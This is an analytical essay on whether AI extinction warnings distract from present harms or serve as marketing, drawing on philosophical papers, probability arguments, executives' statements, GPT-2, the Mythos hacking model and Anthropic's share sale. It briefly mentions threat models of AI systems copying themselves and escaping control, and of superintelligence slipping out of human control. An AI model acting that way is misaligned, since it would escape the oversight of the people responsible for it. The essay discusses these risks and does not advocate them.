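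Swoboda and colleagues published the paper in the academic journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025. Most of them are philosophers at European universities, but Risto Uuk, the second author, also works at FLI, which published the pause letter.

### The distraction argument, step by step

In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
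- Technology executives dominate the policy discussion, where they argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate on laws about AI that may exist one day.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument by listing effects that talk about AI risk is said to have, including hype and something close to regulatory capture. They then add the premise that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. Anyone who accepts these premises has to accept that the talk is a distraction, so a defender of the warnings must reject at least one of them.

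For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation, because it could have both attracted investors and frightened people. That is plausible, though it doesn't rule out Merchant's claim that fear brought in some extra customers.

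The explainers agreed that executives are prominent in AI policy. But tobacco and energy executives were prominent too, and they usually played risks down. Existing wealth and power therefore probably explain AI executives' influence better than talk of extinction does.

Swoboda and colleagues have weaker evidence about what companies say in public. They say Google showed concern about present harms in February 2024, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. But Pichai was responding to a public embarrassment, and the critics' claim is about what executives choose to discuss when nobody is forcing them. The paper also cites OpenAI whistleblowers who accused the company of using restrictive agreements to keep staff from warning regulators about safety risks. But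 a company could do that and still talk publicly about distant catastrophes.

On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who signed bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. One governor can't show what politicians tend to do, and legislators had already spent time passing the bill he vetoed. President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, is a better example. Swoboda and colleagues concede that the British government's AI Safety Summit emphasized existential risk, but reply that climate summits likewise put global warming ahead of habitat loss. A critic could accept the comparison and still object that time on the summit's agenda was limited.

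On whether the four effects lead to distraction, they argue that attention is not always zero-sum, citing data that the blogger Erich Grunewald collected in 2023. They allow that there may be some tradeoffs. For example, someone worried about bias might want to spend money cleaning up a dataset, while someone worried about extinction might think that would achieve nothing. They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported". This is a fair verdict on the case critics had made, but there may still have been a distraction that nobody had demonstrated.

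Swoboda and colleagues also do not address the critics' best account of how distraction might work. Richards and colleagues had argued in an essay that regulators, the public and AI researchers have limited time, which could be true even if none of the four effects had happened. Swoboda and colleagues cite the essay only for a different argument, that people would have many chances to stop a superintelligence.

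Uuk's job at FLI doesn't make any of these premises false. It might make a reader more careful about the examples because, although anyone can look up what Newsom signed, it is much harder to notice which politicians the paper leaves out.

### What a motive can show

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim false because of where it came from or who gains from it. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that she would lose otherwise. Her motive is no reason to think the position is wrong. If the position had cost her donations, we might admire her courage, but that courage would not make the position right. Explainers are more likely to need this second point. Hinton's resignation from Google and Yudkowsky's lack of a product to sell are not evidence of how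 a superintelligent machine would behave.

Klement also explains why a bad origin rarely disproves a claim. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions with a magic eight-ball, a fortune-telling toy, will still be right about half the time. To conclude from its origin that a belief is probably false, we would need to know that its source is wrong more often than right, and such sources are rare.

People sometimes cite somebody's belief in a claim as evidence for it. The extinction statement works this way, since it is one sentence without an argument, followed by names. It encourages readers to conclude that the danger is probably real because so many people who understand AI signed. Klement thinks it is fair to answer that kind of argument with a different explanation of the belief, even an unflattering one. A critic who says that executives signed because it was good for business is therefore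 giving a legitimate reply to the statement, but is not answering Bengio's reasons for expecting superhuman machines.

Some critics were careful about this. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* objects that the executives want to profit from bringing people fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". Someone could make that complaint about trust while believing that AI is dangerous.

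Trust matters more when other evidence is hard to judge. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) makes this point about religious belief. It argues that if we had incontrovertible evidence that God exists, it wouldn't matter what psychological quirk leads people to believe it, but we don't have such evidence. Most readers similarly can't check a claim about what a neural network will do when it becomes more capable, so they have to decide whom to believe. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* advises policymakers in this position to ask whether the experts have relevant interests or biases.

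The philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the same advice in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), and illustrates it with a study of research on new cancer drugs. Researchers reached unfavorable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Goldman points out that interests can distort an expert's opinion even when the expert is sincere. New Lines Magazine's remark that Musk might believe his own warnings therefore doesn't settle how reliable they are.

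In his blog post *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky also agrees that the origin of evidence can be relevant to judging it, "as in the case of a trusted expert". He and Soares were right that executives' motives don't bear on how machines would behave, but those motives do bear on how much a reader should learn from an executive's warning.

### How much a warning is worth

We can estimate how much difference a motive makes, using illustrative numbers. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance the danger is real. An executive who profits from alarm would issue a warning with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it weren't.

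In 1,000 cases like this, the danger would be real in 100, and the executive would warn in 80 of those. The danger would not be real in the other 900, and the executive would warn in 540 of those. Of the 620 warnings, 80 would be correct, so a warning should raise the reader's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10% to about 13%.

Suppose the warning comes from a scientist with nothing to gain, who would give it with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.15 if it weren't. She would warn in 60 of the 100 cases where the danger is real and 135 of the 900 where it isn't, so after hearing her warning the reader should put the chance of real danger at about 31%. She would miss more real dangers than the executive, but her warning is stronger evidence because she raises far fewer false alarms.

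If the reader had mistaken the executive for someone disinterested and then learned about the profits, they should lower their estimate from 31% to 13%. They would have no reason to go below the original 10%, because learning of a motive removes support the warning seemed to provide but is not evidence that the danger is unreal.

A warning could push the reader's belief below 10% only if executives were more likely to warn of an unreal danger than a real one. Merchant came close to suggesting this when he wrote that a company that truly feared its tool wouldn't put it on a search engine. If executives warned of real dangers with probability 0.3 and unreal ones with probability 0.6, a warning should reduce the reader's belief to about 5%. PauseAI thought that companies lose by admitting to danger, which would make their false alarms rare. If the probability of a false alarm were only 0.05,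 and that of warning of a real danger were still 0.3, a warning should raise the reader's belief to 40%. Merchant and PauseAI disagreed about how companies behave, which neither logic nor a list of fallacies can settle.

We should discount reassurance in the same way. Andreessen and LeCun both had commercial reasons to call the danger imaginary, whether or not it was. Goldman notes that experts on both sides of a dispute often have compromising interests.

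### Ten signatures

Explainers often answered suspicion about executives by pointing to how many other people had signed the warnings. But the number of signers matters less than whether they made up their own minds. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once we know what the guru thinks, hearing it from a follower gives us no further evidence, even if the guru is usually right.

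Goldman proves this using the probabilities that a speaker would agree in each case. Call the claim H and the speakers X and Y. If we have already heard X support H, the extra weight of Y's agreement is:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the result is 1 and the reader's opinion shouldn't change. Someone who copies X only 40% of the time also adds no evidence, as long as the figure is 40% whether H is true or false.

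The table extends the example above, still starting from 10%, to ten scientists with nothing to gain.

| Who gives the warning | What the reader should then believe |
|---|---|
| One executive who profits from alarm | 13% |
| One disinterested scientist | 31% |
| Ten scientists, nine of whom copy the first | 31% |
| Ten scientists, nine of whom follow the others with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it isn't | 56% |
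| Ten scientists who each reach the view separately | Over 99.99% |

Hardly anyone thinks that ten signatures make extinction nearly certain, so most people must already assume that signers influence one another. Also, if a commercial motive leads one company's chief executive to raise a false alarm, it probably leads competitors' chief executives to raise the same one, so warnings from three of them are not much stronger evidence than a warning from one.

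Scientists who have talked to each other can still count as separate sources of evidence. Goldman allows for this when a person hears someone else's reasons, looks hard for flaws and ends up agreeing. If Bengio read Bostrom's arguments and tried seriously to refute them, his agreement adds some evidence, and much more than it would if he had agreed because Hinton did.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady thinks that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle can certainly be doubted for real followers, because people choose whom to follow, and a careful person's choice of guru may be evidence about the guru. Even then, ten signatures would be weaker evidence than ten separate investigations.

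Some social facts about AI safety are therefore relevant to whether the danger is real, including who trained whom, who pays for the research, and whether a researcher who stops believing in the danger can keep a job. Critics who ask about these facts aren't necessarily changing the subject, and explainers who cite a hundred professors need to answer them.

The timeline that PauseAI and Yudkowsky and Soares offered helps answer the hype objection, which holds that the warnings are advertising. But if most later warnings derive from a few writers in the early 2000s, they may be less independent than they look, and a skeptic has a reason to treat them as fewer independent opinions.

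### Why single out these two worries?

The distraction objection is older than ChatGPT. In July 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in the Washington Post that people should worry about what AI was already doing and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, complained about the article, and some of his readers defended Acemoglu by saying that the public has a limited amount of interest in AI.

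Alexander answered the distraction objection in Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* He asked why nobody says that we should worry about police faking evidence instead of police brutality, or about people dying of pneumonia instead of preparing for pandemics. He argued that concern about one problem usually helps closely related problems and hardly competes with concern about unrelated ones. He thought a few problems might fall in between, related enough to draw on the same resources but not enough to help each other, though he found it odd that AI should be the only example.

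Alexander considered money as well as attention. In 2021, funding for work on long-term AI risk came from people like Elon Musk and from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund concerned with threats to humanity's future. He thought that if the fund gave up on AI, it would probably spend the money on pandemics or nuclear war, and none would go to unemployment or biased software.

Alexander did find a real case of competition, in an article arguing that money for curing disabilities should go to supporting disabled people instead. The argument made sense because some agencies and charities have a fixed budget for disability. This exception became more important after 2023, when governments took up AI. A legislative committee can hold only so many hearings, and its officials can write only so many AI bills at once, so critics who complained about lost time in legislatures had a better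 case than those who complained about Musk's donations.

Two causes can also compete without anyone mentioning it. Alexander himself suggested that campaigners might have a gentleman's agreement not to attack each other's causes. He suspected that critics broke it for long-term AI risk because they thought the subject was silly and that nothing would be lost by defunding it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, borrowed some of Alexander's examples but thought he hadn't been cynical enough. Byrnes thinks the dispute is about group status. If a government acts to prevent extinction, that implies people like Yudkowsky were right and people like Gebru were wrong. Yudkowsky's side then gets more interviews and more respect for its other opinions, and Gebru's side gets less of both. The comparison with the police fails because mostly the same people complain about police brutality and about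 faked evidence.

Byrnes tested the idea on an argument people do make, that fighting drug cartels is a distraction from treating addiction. An American on the left might well say this, and it sounds natural because people who want to fight cartels and people who want addiction clinics are usually political opponents. He did not claim that anyone consciously reasons about AI in this way.

One reader gave Byrnes a simpler explanation that didn't depend on anyone caring about status. Someone who thought the extinction danger was imaginary would object to the attention it got, just as a police reformer would object to newspapers full of stories about officers possessed by demons.

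Byrnes meant to explain away the objection, but his account gives critics a stronger version of it. Officials invite some people to testify and leave out others, who then have less influence over every law the officials discuss. The reply "We can work on both" doesn't help someone who has lost a seat on the committee. Bengio's earlier remarks on "marginalized voices" did not resolve this problem.

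### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

Häggström, a mathematician who says his heart is mostly with AI safety, expected the AI safety and AI ethics communities to accuse each other of taking all the attention. Instead, he found that the demands to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Safety researchers seldom complained to him about ethicists' work, and were mostly annoyed at hearing that their own should stop. This doesn't tell us who is right, because we would expect ethicists to do most of the complaining if safety really were crowding out ethics.

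Häggström uses a simple model to describe how AI safety might crowd out AI ethics. Both are parts of a larger field, the study of AI's effects on society. If the larger field gets a fixed amount of attention, ethics loses whatever safety gains. If interest in safety makes the whole field grow, ethics may gain too. He says we can't work out which happens without data.

He thinks the more important question is whether the danger is real. If Whittaker is right to call it a ghost story, work on it deserves less money even if that work takes nothing from anyone else. If she is wrong, efforts to silence safety researchers are misguided. So the two sides often can't agree on whether talk of extinction is a distraction because they disagree about whether extinction is a real danger.

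Häggström finds the arguments for the danger strong and says that ethicists rarely explain what is wrong with them, so he offers psychological explanations, which he admits are speculative. Ethicists may have joked about science fiction so often that they came to believe the subject was silly. Those who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups may struggle with a danger that would kill everyone. He also blames his own side, because safety researchers used to talk so much about people living millions of years from now that the problem may not have sounded urgent.

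Häggström also uses genetic reasoning when he explains his opponents' disbelief by habit and ideology, just as Merchant explained Altman's warnings by marketing. He does at least argue first that the danger is real, so his case for it doesn't depend on the psychology. But if this kind of explanation is legitimate, ethicists can also use it to explain why safety researchers believe in the danger.

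Häggström adds a third camp, the accelerationists, such as Andreessen and LeCun, who fear that regulation will slow AI down. People have paired the three camps in every possible way. In a public debate in June 2023, LeCun and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark about whether the danger was real. Häggström, like Bengio in 2024, wants ethics and safety to unite against the accelerationists. Émile Torres, who criticizes both safety and accelerationism, groups them together because they share intellectual roots and, according to Torres, would both race toward superintelligence once they thought it was safe. Häggström rejects this grouping but sees some evidence for it, because the heads of the leading labs signed the extinction statement and kept racing.

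Each pairing makes sense for a different question. Mitchell and LeCun could agree that extinction was unlikely without agreeing about how to regulate companies. The alliance that Häggström and Bengio want would hold together on rules that restrain companies now, but might split over whether anyone should ever build a superintelligence.

### Droughts and sea levels

Bengio and the AISafety.info writers compared AI to droughts and rising seas. Alexander had earlier used a similar comparison against Acemoglu in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* He imagined someone arguing that because climate change is already causing hurricanes and wildfires, nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100.

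The comparison is a good answer to the claim that present harm rules out future harm. Alexander thought Acemoglu was making this claim, since Acemoglu gave no other reason to dismiss superintelligence. But most of the critics in 2023 were arguing that attention to one problem takes attention away from the other. To answer them, an explainer has to show that AI's present and future harms are connected in the way that droughts and sea levels are.

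One of Alexander's readers, Eugene Norman, objected that future warming is the same process as present warming, only further along, whereas the narrow AI of 2021 might never lead to superintelligence. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* that there is no sharp line between narrow and general AI. A formula that helps decide who gets parole will never learn chess, but a Google DeepMind program that had taught itself Go went on to master chess and shogi, and researchers were building systems that could learn a wider range of tasks. The general-purpose models released since then have made his answer much stronger.

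Two problems can come from the same technology and need different solutions. Cutting carbon emissions helps with both droughts and rising sea levels, but correcting a biased hiring program does little to keep people in control of a superintelligence, unless the same audits or research tools help with both problems. The Center for AI Safety's list of shared policies is better evidence of such overlap than the climate comparison. Climate policies also compete for money, since money spent on flood defenses today can't be spent on reducing emissions.

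The comparison also assumes that the future danger is real. We have measurements of rising seas, but a skeptic will say that nothing similar exists for extinction by AI. When Bengio switched his example to child labor in 2024, he no longer had to show that the two subjects are connected, but it became harder to argue that the same regulations would help with both.

One of Alexander's readers offered the comparison of an engineer in Constantinople in 1400 who predicts that gunpowder will someday destroy whole cities. The engineer is more or less right, but he can do nothing useful about nuclear weapons and ought to be worrying about Ottoman cannons. Alexander answered that the cannons were also a future danger, compared with fireworks that kept people awake at night. He thought most such comparisons depended on whether someone had picked a case where people would have been right to worry.

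## The record on AI danger as marketing

The columnist Brian Merchant thought AI companies benefit from frightening people, while the protest group PauseAI thought it hurts them. Executives have been talking about the dangers of AI for more than ten years, so we can compare what they said and did with what each side would have predicted. An episode helps us decide between the two views only if it would be much more likely under one than the other, and several of the best-known episodes would not be.

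### Before there were companies

Warnings about AI danger are older than the companies accused of inventing them. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) credits the mathematician I. J. Good with the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Writing in the 1960s, Good already wondered whether people would stay in control. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge named the "physical extinction of the human race" as a possible result. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. DeepMind dates from 2010, OpenAI from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021.

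Katja Grace writes on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that when she went to stay with people worried about AI near San Francisco in 2009, there seemed to be about twenty of them locally. She wasn't convinced, and spent a few months arguing with them. By 2016 she was leading a survey of AI researchers, whose median answer gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly (for example, human extinction). OpenAI was then a nonprofit about a year old and had nothing to sell.

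A later survey found more worry. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that Grace and her colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024, most of them academics, and that over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe outcome. The 2016 figure is better evidence of where the worry came from, though, because by 2024 the respondents had been hearing executives' warnings for a year or more.

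These dates show that the companies did not invent the danger, but the warnings also helped to create the companies. Yudkowsky's institute was founded to build safe advanced AI. Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea of human-level AI seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype and came to fear AI after reading Yudkowsky, invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a company built on the fear that AI could end humanity, now losing the allies who helped to make it.

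Attracting funders and staff is probably the best-documented way the warnings have benefited AI companies. Even if everyone involved is sincere, someone who believes that superintelligence is coming, and that careless people might build it first, has a reason to fund or join a lab that promises to be careful.

### What executives said, and to whom

People argue about Altman more than any other executive, and he has changed his emphasis several times. The journalist Garrison Lovely collected statements about extinction that Altman and other technology leaders had made up to late 2024. The table adds Altman's Senate testimony and three later statements, from Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026) and Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

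| Date | Setting | What Altman said |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | His blog, before OpenAI existed | Superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence |
| June 2015 | Public remarks, while he was helping to found OpenAI | AI will most likely end the world, but there will be great companies in the meantime |
| May 2023 | US Senate | Mostly privacy, disinformation, jobs and other present harms |
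| May 2023 | The extinction statement | Signed it |
| November 2023 | Interview | He doesn't think everyone will go extinct, and expects things to be great |
| September 2024 | Blog post, "The Intelligence Age" | Nothing about extinction; the one downside he specifies is disruption to jobs |
| April 2026 | Post after a firebombing | Fear and anxiety about AI are justified |
| August 2026 | Podcast | The industry talks about extinction and lost jobs and has failed to explain the benefits |
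| September 2026 | Public remarks | Safety, and not business pressure, must set OpenAI's pace |

At the Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 line and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treated the hearing as proof that Altman was two-faced. It was a little less damning than that, because Blumenthal had raised jobs first and Altman later said his worst fear was that the industry would do significant harm to the world. He also proposed testing whether models could copy themselves and escape. Still, someone who heard only his testimony might not have guessed what he had written in 2015.

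Altman published "The Intelligence Age" nine days before OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion funding round, and left extinction out. In August 2026, with OpenAI reportedly considering going public, he complained that this kind of talk made AI look terrifying. Neither fits Merchant's theory well, because if talk of extinction attracts investors, Altman should have been most alarming when he was asking them for money. But his record doesn't look like steady, sincere alarm either. He may have changed his mind, or used the danger to get attention while OpenAI was small and stopped once the product could attract customers without it. Lovely's explanation is that founders who really were worried learned to say less under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators.

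Most leaders of the largest technology companies never joined in the warnings. Lovely found that Elon Musk was the only person then running such a company who said explicitly that AI threatened human existence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, said "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and Andy Jassy, who now runs Amazon, wrote to shareholders in 2024 about AI's benefits without mentioning extinction. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not worried about human-level AI arriving soon. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that everyone else needs, compared AI to a microwave oven. According to *Sam Altman says trust me* (Marcus, 2026), he was still saying in September 2026 that everything would be fine.

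Lovely asks why more of these people don't warn of extinction, if warning is good for business. One of his examples, taken from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, is useful because it happened in private. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings. His reasoning was like PauseAI's: he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

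This is a good answer to anyone who blames "Big Tech" as a whole, but a weaker one to someone who blames OpenAI and Anthropic. A startup that loses money has to convince investors that it is about to build something unprecedented, while Amazon can point to its profits. Microsoft also owns a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon owns one in Anthropic, so both could gain from someone else's warning. And the leaders of all three top labs have talked about the danger. One reader of worldspiritsockpuppet thought that most of them would be more dismissive if such talk were purely bad for the industry. The same reader also offered an innocent explanation, that the people who start AI companies are the ones who expect AI to be a very big deal.

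Dario Amodei's statements from before he had a company are harder to explain as marketing. Alexander cites a 62-page record of a debate about AI safety strategy between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise on policy. Hedley proposed to the executives that AI labs form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic arms race, perhaps under a body like NATO. According to Hedley's account in the New Yorker, which Alexander quotes, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how they could raise more money.

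Marketing doesn't explain why Amodei was worried about AI in 2013, or why he raised the subject in a meeting with no customers present, but sincere concern does. This is fairly good evidence that he believed in the danger, though it doesn't show how Anthropic's sales staff use that belief now.

### GPT-2

Critics accused OpenAI of frightening people for publicity well before ChatGPT. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, and held back the full version because people might use it for fake news, impersonation or spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Grace, whose household asked GPT-2 to name their house, remembers the model as "hilarious and useless, but also magical and wild".

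OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 fits both a bid for publicity and honest caution. OpenAI announced a model too dangerous to share shortly before looking for money, as a company seeking publicity might. It set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. But OpenAI also released the model slowly, watched for misuse, and released the rest after seeing none, as a company honestly unsure about the risk would. The episode is also rather poor evidence about warnings of extinction, since OpenAI's public worry was mostly about spam and lies.

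### Mythos

The argument over GPT-2 resumed on a much larger scale in April 2026, this time over a model whose abilities outsiders could measure. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because the model was too good at hacking. Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It shared the model with 11 partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and with more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers got similar tools.

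Reactions were divided from the start. On the day of the announcement, the independent developer Simon Willison defended the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026), writing that it "sounds necessary to me". The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a skeptic who suspected hype and complained that Anthropic was describing a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate.

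The UK government's AI Security Institute soon evaluated Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up over earlier ones, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But Quinn, reporting on the tests for the technology site Digit, noted that the institute could not determine whether the model would be able to attack well-defended systems.

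In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates finding a flaw in software from exploiting it, which means working out how to use a known flaw to do something unauthorized. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploitation and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch AI thought some skeptics had called the two models about equal partly because they had seen results for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos.

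Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos's ability to find software flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching. In curl, heavily checked data-transfer software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at this than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities weren't just "hype", although it couldn't confirm a big jump in all areas.

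This counts against the crudest version of the hype objection, in which the company makes the danger up. It is much weaker evidence about motive. A company that wanted to impress the world's biggest software buyers would have strong reason to give them exclusive access to a model too dangerous for everyone else, followed by a price list ($25 per million tokens, or pieces of text, for input and $125 per million for output). But a company that was worried would also want the people who run important software to have the model first.

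Later events are a little more informative. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that by May OpenAI was limiting its own hacking model to vetted defenders. OpenAI may have seen the same danger, or it may have seen how well exclusivity had worked. In October Anthropic was still requiring security professionals to qualify before they could use its models with fewer safeguards. A company that only wanted headlines in April could have dropped the restrictions by then, so this is slight evidence that the worry was sincere. But the worry was about hackers, and someone could share it and still think that extinction is a fantasy.

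### Hubinger's post and the share sale

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in early September 2026, a few weeks before the company hoped to go public, and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, people widely saw this as either a terrible communications mistake or deliberate fear marketing.

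Coxon had tried to preempt the second reading by writing that this was not a marketing stunt. A week later, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argued that AI insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is of the highest importance and demands unprecedented investment. By contrast, The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* said that Hubinger had potentially complicated the share sale.

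If this was marketing, we'd expect a message that made the product sound powerful and the company sound capable of handling it. Hubinger made the product sound powerful but the company sound unprepared. "We have no plan" is an odd thing to tell people who are about to buy the company's shares. Alexander estimates that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity by leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo had earlier risked about $2 million when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it. Giving up or risking that much money is decent evidence that a person means what he says, and I would expect few advertisers to do it.

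But an insincere employer can still benefit from sincere employees. Anthropic might have welcomed Hubinger's post without having asked for it, and outsiders can't tell whether a company tolerates its staff's honesty or profits from it.

Anthropic then put the warning in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to possible investors, which said that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters report, counted roughly 80 pages of risks in the 261-page main body, against 48 pages describing the business. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, had devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risks. Companies have to disclose risks to investors by law, and a company that leaves one out may face lawsuits later. Lawyers would therefore have wanted a section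 on extinction whether or not anybody at Anthropic was afraid, particularly after Hubinger's post.

A company's spending would be harder to fake, but Anthropic did not disclose its safety budget in the prospectus. Earlier in September, it had said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. Ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to pace itself, the company released a new version of its Opus model. A cynic will see that as evidence that the warnings were insincere, but a worried executive who thinks that rivals would carry on without him might do the same. Amodei had already feared such a race in 2017.

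On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Anthropic's shares had already been trading for five days, so the story came too late to excite buyers ahead of that sale. But OpenAI had not yet held its own, and journalists choose when to publish. An unreleased model also earns nothing from customers, though a rumor about it can still make the company seem far ahead. Sincere worry among the staff explains the report somewhat better than marketing does, but the report is weak evidence about the people who run the companies.

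Some of the people who fear AI most were meanwhile trying to hurt Anthropic. Shortly before the sale, Nobel and Turing prize winners signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). Beff Jezos, a well-known advocate of building AI faster, also signed, so the signers can't all have had the same complaint.

### Whether fear sells

In October, the media scholar Michael Serazio argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings like Coxon's are part of the sales pitch for AI, "intentional or not". The reasoning is that if AI is powerful enough to wipe out civilization, it must also be able to handle everyday tasks such as email.

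Serazio's own research makes this less convincing. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes that included efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. Companies pay for commercials to persuade customers, and these themes are quite ordinary. Perhaps frightening claims work better when they come from someone who doesn't seem to be selling anything, but then the commercials can't be evidence for that.

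Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked several analysts and investors about extinction in the week of Hubinger's post. Naveen Sarma of the ratings firm S&P said the question didn't necessarily come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the warnings helped, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. He said you want this sort of attention when you are presenting a company to investors.

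Singh's mechanism is more specific than Merchant's, and it explains well how warnings about hacking could raise sales. A bank that has read about Mythos has good reason to pay for something similar to check its own software. I can't see how the mechanism applies to warnings about extinction, since a subscription wouldn't protect the bank from that. If warnings do raise sales, the ones about hacking probably account for most of the increase.

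The investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some people worried talk of AI's dangers could backfire by leading the White House to take a share of the company. Mark Malek, of the brokerage Siebert, was much more concerned about an ordinary failure, like the flawed update that wiped out a good part of the security company CrowdStrike's market value.

On 19 November, investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion and that the price ended the first day 17% higher. So a written warning of extinction did not put buyers off, but we can't tell from the sale whether it attracted any, because they were also buying one of the fastest-growing businesses in the world.

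To test whether warnings raise investment or sales, researchers would have to compare people who had heard the warning with similar people who hadn't. They could, for example, show investors two versions of a prospectus, or ask software buyers what they would pay after reading different news stories. A handful of interviews and a successful share sale don't provide that comparison. Nor can we use Anthropic's share price to measure the effect of Hubinger's post, because the shares didn't start trading until about ten weeks after it.

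## Experiments and attention data on distraction

Talk of extinction could draw public concern, news coverage, money and policymakers' time away from AI's present harms. One of these could shift without the others. For example, people might stay as worried about biased software as ever while the only committee that deals with AI spends its year on superintelligence. Anyone who blames the warnings also has to say what would have happened without them, and Swoboda and colleagues found this causal step missing from the critics' argument.

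Public concern is the easiest of the four to measure, and researchers have run experiments on it. The evidence on money and policy consists of some counts from 2023 and a few official documents. There is even less evidence on news coverage, because studies of attention mostly used Google searches and social media followers, which measure readers' interest rather than what editors printed.

### What headlines did to people's worries

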